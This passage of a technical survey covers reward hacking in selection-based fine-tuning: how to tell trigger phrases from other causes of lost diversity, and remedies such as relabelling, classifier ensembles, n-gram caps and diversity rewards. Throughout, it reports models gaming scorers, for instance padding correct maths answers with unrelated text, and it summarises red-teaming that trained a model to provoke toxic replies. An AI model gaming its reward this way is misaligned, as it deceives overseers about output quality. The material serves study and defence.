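In a test on handwritten digits, verifiers trained on fewer real images led to early plateaus or decline. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images for each digit, since easy digits would otherwise have filled the training set. Even so, they suspect the verifier rejected too many less typical images. Good early results from selection therefore don't guarantee good results in later rounds with the same classifier.

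### Tests that separate the causes

A developer can distinguish the causes with edits to the texts, a second classifier, simple counts and a control run. Each gives a different result depending on why diversity fell:

| Test | Fragment exploitation | Narrow training data | Reused random numbers | Few good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the fragment and rescore | Score falls, quality does not | Little change | Little change | Score falls because the answer is gone |
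| Insert it into poor texts and rescore | Score rises | Little change | Little change | Little change if the text stays wrong |
| Score with an independent classifier | Accepts fewer outputs as the fragment spreads | Agrees with the first | No particular disagreement | Agrees with the first |
| Follow the fragment's share | Jumps at selection | Changes at fine-tuning, towards its share of the data | High in the first samples, then rises each round | Answer's share rises with accuracy |
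| Train on randomly selected outputs | Keeps most diversity | Loses about as much | Loses about as much | Keeps the wrong answers |

**Deleting the fragment** from accepted outputs and rescoring them shows how many were accepted because of it. People should also judge the edited texts, because a lower score is correct when the edit has removed evidence of quality. Deletion can also break the grammar, as when "pure joy" is cut from "the film is pure joy", and the classifier may be reacting to that instead.

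A language model can repair the sentence, but it may change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. For a text that contains the phrase, the estimate is

effect = r(phrase removed, then put back) − r(phrase removed)

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so any change it always makes, such as correcting spelling, affects both scores and cancels out. This works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the phrase. Comparing the average scores of texts with and without the phrase is much less reliable, because those texts may differ in many other ways.

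Automatic checks can remove some bad edits. *DynaCF* (2026) discards an edited text if it shares too few tokens with the original. It sets stricter limits for mathematics and code, where a small edit can make a correct answer wrong, and requires the edited text in such fields to keep all the original numbers.

**Inserting the fragment into poor texts** is the most direct test, because it estimates the gain in score that defines a trigger fragment. Removing "pure joy" from a glowing review may not change whether the classifier accepts it, even if adding the phrase to a hostile review is enough to get that review accepted. As a control, the developer can insert an ordinary phrase of the same length to see whether any addition raises the score.

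*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines the ideal as invariance, meaning that changing only an irrelevant feature leaves the score unchanged. As with the gain, this applies only to edits that don't change the true label. Such an edit could also help explain the word "invisible" in the experiment by Perez and colleagues. The test would be to change that word in the question, keep the chatbot's reply, and see whether the classifier still calls the reply offensive.

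**An independent classifier** needs to be trained on different labelled data and, ideally, built on a different language model, since reward models built on the same one can share its biases. If the original classifier's scores rise while the independent one's fall, reward hacking is likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, uses this kind of divergence to tell reward hacking from entropy collapse. In entropy collapse, the model stops exploring and its outputs become identical, even if the score has no flaw. This often happens because the algorithm limits how fast unlikely tokens can gain probability.

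This test can detect a flaw without identifying the fragment. It can also miss a flaw, because two classifiers trained on different film reviews may both have learned to classify "pure joy" as praise. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than a reader's judgement.

The share of outputs containing the fragment is easy to count before selection, after selection and after fine-tuning. A jump at selection suggests that the classifier favors the fragment, though that preference may be justified. If the share is about the same in the sampled and selected sets and rises only after fine-tuning, the training or the sampler is the more likely cause. Liu and Han suggest checking whether a batch shares one seed, whether the seed changes between rounds, and whether outputs for different prompts begin alike. In five of their models, 6% to 9% of texts began with the same three words as another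 text when the seed was shared, compared with at most 0.3% when seeds were separate.

Counts also help when the fragment entered the training data long before anyone noticed it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Such a search shows where a model could have learned a habit, but not whether outputs with that habit had received higher scores.

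**A control trained on randomly selected outputs** shows how much diversity the model would have lost without the classifier. The control should use the same starting model, training settings and number of outputs for each prompt. Otherwise, a difference in the mix of prompts could be mistaken for an effect of the score. Feng and colleagues included random selection in their summarisation experiment, but compared only the quality of the results. The control requires an extra training run. Small differences may also be noise, since distinct-4 after three rounds changed by up to 0.017 when Liu and Han repeated three of their shared-seed runs with the same seed.

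If the control keeps its diversity, selection caused the loss. The developer still needs the insertion test to find out whether the classifier was at fault.

### Three invented cases

In the first case, a film-review model writes "pure joy" in nearly every review, and the evidence fits fragment exploitation. When the developer deletes the phrase from 200 accepted reviews, the classifier accepts only 70 of them. Readers find 120 of the reviews positive both before and after the edit. Adding the phrase to hostile reviews gets more than half of them accepted, while adding "two hours" changes almost nothing. An independent classifier accepts 125 of the original 200, close to the readers' count. In the first round, the phrase appeared in 0.5% of the samples but 19% of the selected set, and a control model trained on randomly selected reviews still uses it in 0.5% of its reviews.

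If the phrase had started in 3% of the samples, stayed at 3% after selection, and then reached 20% in both the trained model and the control, the classifier would have contributed little to the increase. The developer should then check the seeds.

In the second case, a model answers "What is 17 × 6?" 16 times. Nine of the answers are "102" before training, and all 16 are afterwards. Distinct-n falls sharply because the model now always gives the right answer. The checking program rejects an output if "102" is deleted, which is correct because no answer remains. Inserting "102" into wrong answers to "What is 23 × 4?" does not get them accepted. A second checking program gives the same results as the first. The control trained on random answers has more varied outputs because it still makes mistakes.

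*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks into eight types by the kind of variety a user would want. A factual question with one answer needs no variety. Solutions to a mathematics problem should reach the same final answer, but their methods may differ. If the model showed its working, the developer could compare the methods among the correct solutions, as Karouzos and colleagues did for other tasks. If all 16 outputs began with "Solution:", the developer would also need to run a separate insertion test on that word, because some judge models accept it with no answer after it.

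In the third case, a model's stories use a wide vocabulary, but most are about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter from a dead brother. Distinct-n is normal, and no phrase is common enough to delete. Jain and colleagues treat plot and setting as the kinds of variety that matter in creative writing. They asked people whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs, covering various kinds of prompt, were meaningfully different. Judge models that were told what kind of difference to look for correlated with the majority judgment at 0.90 or higher, while a measure of shared vocabulary correlated with it at less than 0.7.

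The developer can adapt the tests by treating the plot as the fragment. Springer and colleagues had a judge model label each story's main character, location, genre, narrative structure and four other features, then computed the entropy of the labels. Suppose such labels show the lighthouse plot in 35% of the sampled stories, 36% of the selected ones, and 37% of both the trained model's and the control's stories. Suppose also that rewriting stories with a different plot of similar quality leaves their scores unchanged. In that case, the lack of diversity existed before selection, probably because of earlier training, and the classifier neither caused nor removed it.

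If selection had instead raised the plot's share from 35% to 80%, and weak stories scored higher after being rewritten with the lighthouse plot, the classifier would be at fault. Readers would have to confirm that the new plot had not made the stories better. This would be reward hacking through a plot, and a developer searching for repeated words would miss it.

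## What prevents the failure, and at what cost

A developer who has found a trigger fragment can change the classifier, the selection rule or the training, or reward variety directly. Most of these remedies reduce the damage but don't eliminate it, and they require labels or computing time, or reduce the improvement that selection would otherwise bring.

### Repairing the classifier

The most direct repair is to have people label the model's latest outputs and retrain the classifier on those labels. Labelling outputs the classifier selected exposes more of its mistakes. In the film-review example, 200 of the original reviews contain "pure joy" about once, while 200 selected reviews contain it about 39 times. If 40% of those uses are sarcastic, the labellers find about 15 of the mistakes the classifier needs to learn from. The sincere uses should stay in the data too. A classifier that saw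 the phrase only in sarcastic reviews might learn to reject it everywhere, much as some newer reward models penalise long answers because their developers had corrected a bias towards them.

Relabelling helped in Casper and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment on false statements. But a repair covers only the flaws people have found, so labelling has to continue for as long as training does. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, another fragment soon replaced the one they had blocked. Yu and colleagues argue that developers can collect representative good answers fairly easily but cannot list every way of gaming a score.

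Adding short and empty texts as negative examples takes less work, because nobody has to read them. Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge this way, using 20,000 opening sentences that contained no answer. The method suits tasks in which an empty output is always wrong. But a two-word summary may be faithful to its article, and labelling it unfaithful would teach the classifier something false. For summaries, the developer needs a separate score for how much of the article is covered.

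### Combining several classifiers

If classifiers make different mistakes, a fragment that wrongly gets a high score from one may fail with the others. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the same language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each version five times on the same labelled data to produce 25 reward models. These had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the top score to different outputs more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for chatbot replies.

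Groups of five reward models gave better results than single ones in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Groups whose members had different pretraining did better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some faults remained in every group. Summaries became too short when the score measured factual accuracy and too long when it measured general quality, and chatbots overused stock answer formats. All the members of a group gave these features high scores, so combining their scores did not help.

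How the developer combines the scores also matters. In the earlier model of "pure joy", the score equals true quality plus a bonus of 3.7 for the phrase, and the threshold accepts 2% of plain reviews. Suppose there are now five classifiers, and some of them give the bonus while the others are accurate. After one round, the phrase's share of the selected set would be:

| Classifiers with the flaw | Mean score | Median score | Lowest score |
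|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 12% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 19% | 19% | 19% |

Taking the median score protects against a flaw only when a minority of the classifiers share it. Taking the lowest score looks safest here because the accurate classifiers make no errors. With real reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked worse overall than taking the mean or the median, perhaps because it also gives every good output the score of the model that underrates it most.

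Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much extra classifiers add. Let each of J classifiers have errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two classifiers. The error of their average score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

This equals the variance for J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent classifiers. With ρ = 0.5, five classifiers give the same variance as about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can't reduce it below the variance for two independent ones.

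They also prove that, if extreme errors are rare, best-of-n overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, not counting any error shared by all outputs to the prompt. Here v is the variance of the average error, or a somewhat larger number if the errors are not normally distributed. Halving v would let a developer square the number of samples, for example from 10 to 100, with the same limit on the overstatement.

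Disagreement between the classifiers cannot reveal a flaw they all share. If all five overrate reviews containing "pure joy" by the same amount, their scores are the same as those five accurate classifiers would give to better reviews. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels.

Results from training agree with this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but training still collapsed late, as it did with one. The group's reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), averaging provably reduces reward hacking when the evaluators are unbiased, but evaluators built on the same base model often share errors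 and drift towards the same flawed preferences.

Pretraining five models is expensive, which pushes developers towards that kind of group. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs in which several small scoring layers share one underlying model, and therefore whatever that model learned in pretraining. A developer who can afford only two classifiers probably gains more from building them on different language models, with different labelled data, than from adding several copies of one.

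### Changing what gets selected

Selection rules don't require retraining the classifier. The film review estimates below are calculated from the pass rates used so far (95% for reviews with "pure joy" and 2% for reviews without it).

A minimum length removes outputs such as "Solution" or a two-word summary. SAGA, a method for improving grammar in Nordic languages, includes such a rule. When scoring Danish or Norwegian text, it counts a sentence as valid only if it has at least five tokens, a subject and a main verb. A minimum length doesn't remove a fragment inside a full-length text, and a model can satisfy it by padding. It would also reject correct short answers, such as "102" for 17 × 6.

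Removing near-duplicates eliminates copies of whole outputs but does little against a shared phrase, because the rest of each text differs. For example, "Pure joy and warm acting" and "pure joy despite clumsy dialogue" share only two of their eight different words, and two 100-word reviews with the same phrase would be even less similar.

A cap on the number of outputs that share an n-gram directly limits how often a phrase appears. Of the 2,465 selected reviews, 475 contain "pure joy". To hold the phrase to 1% of the set, the developer keeps 20 of these and drops 455. If 60% of the dropped reviews are sincere, about 270 good reviews are lost, which is a moderate loss when 1,990 reviews without the phrase remain. The cap also stops the phrase from becoming more common each round, because a model that copies the set exactly starts the next round with the phrase in 1% of its outputs, and the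 same cap applies again.

The developer should set the cap on each phrase relative to the phrase's share before selection, so that it doesn't exclude ordinary n-grams such as "of the", and should allow for an increase that reflects real quality. A cap fails when the model varies its wording, because "sheer joy" and "pure delight" would be capped separately.

A looser threshold weakens the fragment's advantage. If the threshold accepts 2% of plain reviews, the phrase reaches 19%, 92% and 99.8% of the selected set over three rounds. If it accepts 10%, the phrase reaches 5%, 33% and 83%. The looser threshold therefore delays the phrase's spread by about one round, but it lowers average quality in the first round from 2.0 to 1.7. The equivalent for best-of-n is to draw fewer samples, and the best number is the one that gives the highest human ratings or accuracy on checked answers.

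### Pessimistic best-of-n

Yu and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of many samples by lowering the scores of unfamiliar outputs. A reward model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the text into a list of numbers. They took the numbers from one layer, T(x, y), and trained a small second network, P, to predict them. The training examples were the language model's own solutions to school mathematics problems, with no labels for right or wrong. P predicts well for the kind of text it has seen and badly for other text, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

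r(x, y) − λ × ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where r is the reward model's score, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers. The method returns the output with the highest adjusted score. The extra computation costs about as much as scoring each output a second time.

The table gives accuracy at the best number of samples, followed by accuracy at 512 samples, where reward hacking was worst:

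| Selection by | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Harder reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Both together | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On school mathematics, the adjusted score removed most of the loss, and the exact value of λ mattered little as long as the penalty had 60% to 80% of the weight. On the other two sets of problems, selection worked best when it ignored the reward model. This reflects the weakness of the reward model more than the strength of the penalty, and it means that the right value of λ depends on how reliable the reward model's score is.

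In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first of 1,000, and the penalty-adjusted score ranked it 996th. The solution lacked the required final-answer format, which most training solutions had. The penalty seems to have worked partly by lowering the scores of solutions without that format.

A larger second network predicted the reward model's numbers more accurately but led to slightly worse selections. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger network also learned to predict these numbers for unfamiliar text, which made its error less informative. When they replaced the reward model's layer with a randomly initialised network, final accuracy never rose above 74.9%.

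This method is suited to catching fragments that make a text strange. It would probably do little about "pure joy", which is ordinary English in an ordinary review. It could also reduce variety, since it prefers typical outputs. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy but not diversity, and they did not fine-tune a model on the selected outputs. A developer who does should keep using the second network from the first round. If that network were trained on each new model's outputs, it would soon treat a spreading fragment as typical.

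### Limiting how far training can go

A KL penalty penalizes every departure from the starting model, whether or not it is an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty does not correct the score. It can therefore only slow the model's exploitation of a flaw in the score. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, the penalty weight that kept the questions varied also kept the success rate low.

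Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, also tried several penalty weights while training a model to provoke toxic text. Stronger penalties gave more variety but fewer successes, and no weight produced both high variety and many successes. A higher sampling temperature helped a little.

A penalty can also do harm if it is poorly suited to the task. In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) used an optional warm-up that fine-tuned the model on ordinary text with a KL penalty. After four rounds in Danish, the warm-up raised the share of outputs that passed the grammar check from 96.0% to 99.5%. In Norwegian, it lowered that share from 94.5% to 69.5% or less.

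Mixing unselected outputs into the training data limits the fragment more predictably. Let w be the selected part of the training data, p₀ the phrase's share of the original model's outputs and p_t its share of the current model's outputs. If the model copies its data exactly, then

p_{t+1} = w × p_t a ÷ (p_t a + (1 − p_t)b) + (1 − w) × p₀

The first term comes from the selected reviews and the second from the original model. With an even split, "pure joy" levels off near 49%, as in the earlier calculation. By then nearly 98% of the selected half contains the phrase, so the mixture limits the failure without removing it. Other mixtures give:

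| Selected part of the training data | Phrase after one round | Phrase after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 49% |
| 25% | 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

When the trigger is strong, the share of outputs containing the phrase is nearly as large as the share of selected data in the mixture. Using less selected data therefore limits the phrase, but it also reduces the benefits of selection. If only 10% of the data consists of selected reviews, the other 90% trains the model to write as it did before.

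The unselected half has to come from the original model or from people. If it came from the latest model, it would contain the phrase too, and the phrase's share would rise to 10%, 47%, 72%, 86% and eventually 100%. This mistake is easy to make because the latest model's rejected samples are already at hand.

### Rewarding diversity

Another approach is to reward variety directly. Hong and colleagues did this in 2024 with a novelty reward borrowed from research on curiosity in game-playing programs. They trained a small GPT-2 model to make another model produce toxic text, either by adding words to the openings of film reviews or by writing instructions. GPT-2's reward combined a toxicity classifier's score with a bonus for randomness in word choice and two penalties, one for sharing n-grams with anything it had written earlier in training and one for being close to those texts in meaning.

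The outputs were much more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, and at least as many succeeded. Randomness alone had achieved little, presumably because a model can be random and still repeat itself, whereas the novelty terms are computed by comparing each text with all earlier ones. The weights of the novelty terms need tuning, because novelty can otherwise outweigh the original aim.

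Rewarding novelty does not fix the classifier's errors. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 chat model trained to avoid them. In one of the four examples they print, the model politely explains that a child cannot do anything for a parent, and a classifier gives the reply an 85% probability of being toxic. In another, the model denies that college football exists. Few readers would call these odd replies toxic, so some of the variety among the prompts may be different ways to fool a classifier.

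Two studies from September 2025 show how models can exploit the diversity reward itself. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each output's quality score by a diversity score. They compared two diversity scores. One was the share of the output's 4-grams that appeared in no other output for the same prompt. The other was the share of the other outputs that differed from that output in meaning, according to a classifier trained to judge this. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for chat and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics.

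| Reward | Chat: win rate against a reference model | Chat: replies with different meanings | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.3 | 14.3% |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.1 | 23.4% |
| Quality × new 4-grams | 53.8% | 3.6 | 22.5% |
| Quality × different meaning | 55.2% | 5.5 | 26.9% |

In mathematics, the model often raised its 4-gram score by writing in another language or by adding reflections on how hard the problem was. Such text shares few 4-grams with other solutions and does not affect the final answer, which is the only part the program checks. Accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than with the quality-only reward, and three of the four competitions had only 30 problems each, so the printed examples are better evidence of reward hacking than the drop in accuracy.

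The chat results also confirm that distinct-n can miss a large loss of diversity in meaning. After training on quality alone, distinct-4 fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, while the number of different meanings fell by more than half.

The test of meaning did better on every measure in the table, but it is also a classifier and can have flaws too. Li and colleagues print four replies from a 70-billion-parameter model that was trained with this test and asked to pick a number between 1 and 100. The original model chose 53 every time, while the trained one chose 53, 73, 67 and 53. But three of the trained model's four replies also mention a "cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator", which looks very much like a new stock phrase.

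Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, score the diversity of a whole group of outputs at once. They turn each output into a vector that represents its meaning and compute the determinant of the table of similarities between the vectors. For two outputs with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical meanings and 1 for unrelated ones. In a larger group, a single identical pair makes the determinant 0, whereas the average distance between pairs can stay high even when the outputs form only two distant clusters.

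In one comparison, each model was asked 100 times for a city to visit. The model trained on quality alone recommended Tokyo 97 times. The model trained with average distance recommended four cities, with New Orleans and Asheville making up 85 of its answers. The model trained with the determinant recommended eleven, although 45 of its answers were Budapest.

For school mathematics problems, a program first checked only the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text, in one case the beginning of an unrelated problem about powers of 5. Chen and colleagues then tried counting diversity only to the extent that the response resembled the question. The model responded by adding text superficially related to the question. For example, after correctly answering a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks, it started a new problem about walking Bobby's dog.

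Having a reward model score the entire response prevented the failure. Accuracy with one attempt was then about the same as without the diversity term (76.3% against 76.8%), and the chance that at least one of ten attempts was right rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. But this method replaces a checker that is hard to fool with a learned score, which some short fragments may be able to inflate. Removing everything after the final answer before measuring diversity might prevent the failure without giving up the checker, though a model could still pad the text before the answer.

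DivPO, which Li and colleagues included as a comparison, is the closest counterpart for a developer who selects outputs. It takes the most unusual high-scoring output as a good example and the least unusual low-scoring output as a bad one, and trains the model to prefer the good example. In their chat test, DivPO's outputs had 4.3 different meanings, twice as many as with reinforcement learning on quality alone, but its win rate was 43.5% instead of 48.7%.

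### A working alarm

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues built automatic checks for reward hacking into SAGA, which uses a parser, a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence, instead of a classifier. The model writes 8 or 16 continuations of a short opening. SAGA pairs the highest-scoring continuation with a low-scoring one and, if their scores are far enough apart, trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. This is close to selection with fine-tuning, except that the training also includes examples of what to avoid.

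After training, they mark the model as suspect if any of three things happens:

- The share of sentences that the training parser accepts exceeds a second parser's average quality score by more than 0.20.
- Lexical diversity, measured as the moving-average type-token ratio, falls by more than 0.10 from the starting model's value.
- More than 0.15 of the 4-grams in an output are repeats.

In Danish, the full method raised the second parser's acceptance rate from 86% to 99%, and the gap between the parsers stayed at or below 0.15. The reward included a small bonus for lexical diversity. Without this bonus, 98.5% of the outputs still passed the first parser, but the gap widened to 0.22 and set off the alarm. Native speakers preferred the full method's Danish outputs to the starting model's in 69% of comparisons, excluding ties.

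The thresholds do not transfer automatically. In Icelandic, the gap was already 0.465 before training, because the second parser had learned from texts written between the 10th and 18th centuries. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues therefore used a different rule there, under which a model is suspect if the first parser accepts more of its outputs than before training and the second accepts fewer. This rule flagged two reinforcement-learning methods, but for one of them the second parser's rate had fallen by only one percentage point, about four outputs in 400, which could easily be chance. SAGA's second Icelandic round would also be suspect, since the first parser's rate rose from 70.4% to 85.4% while the second's fell from 75.8% to 72.0%. The researchers stopped after one round, when both rates were still above their starting values.

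That decision is the most useful part of the example, because the second parser showed when to stop. But both parsers measure only grammar, and the Icelandic model's exact-match score on a reading test fell from 24.5 to 14.3.

The two word-based checks look only within single outputs, so a developer should add a count of how many outputs share each n-gram.

### An order of checks

A developer can start with the checks that need the fewest resources. Published experiments directly support some of these steps, and the others are advice based on arithmetic.

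1. Before generating any training data, score blank outputs, punctuation and stock openers with the exact prompt and threshold that selection will use. *Tested:* this exposed serious flaws in many judge models.
2. After selection and before fine-tuning, list the n-grams whose share has risen most, and insert the leading ones into poor texts. *Partly tested:* pairs of texts that differ only in formatting have revealed biases in reward models, but the search for rising n-grams is advice.
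3. If a fragment raises the score of poor texts, cap it in the current set, then label selected outputs with and without it and retrain the classifier. *Mostly advice:* retraining has fixed particular flaws, but new ones have followed.
4. Keep some data from the original model or from people in every round. *Tested on images;* the figures for text are calculations.
5. After each round, score fresh outputs with a second classifier built on a different model, have people read a sample, and stop when either judgement gets worse. *Tested:* SAGA used a second parser in this way. How large a change should count as worse is a matter of judgement, and depends on how much the scores vary between repeated runs.
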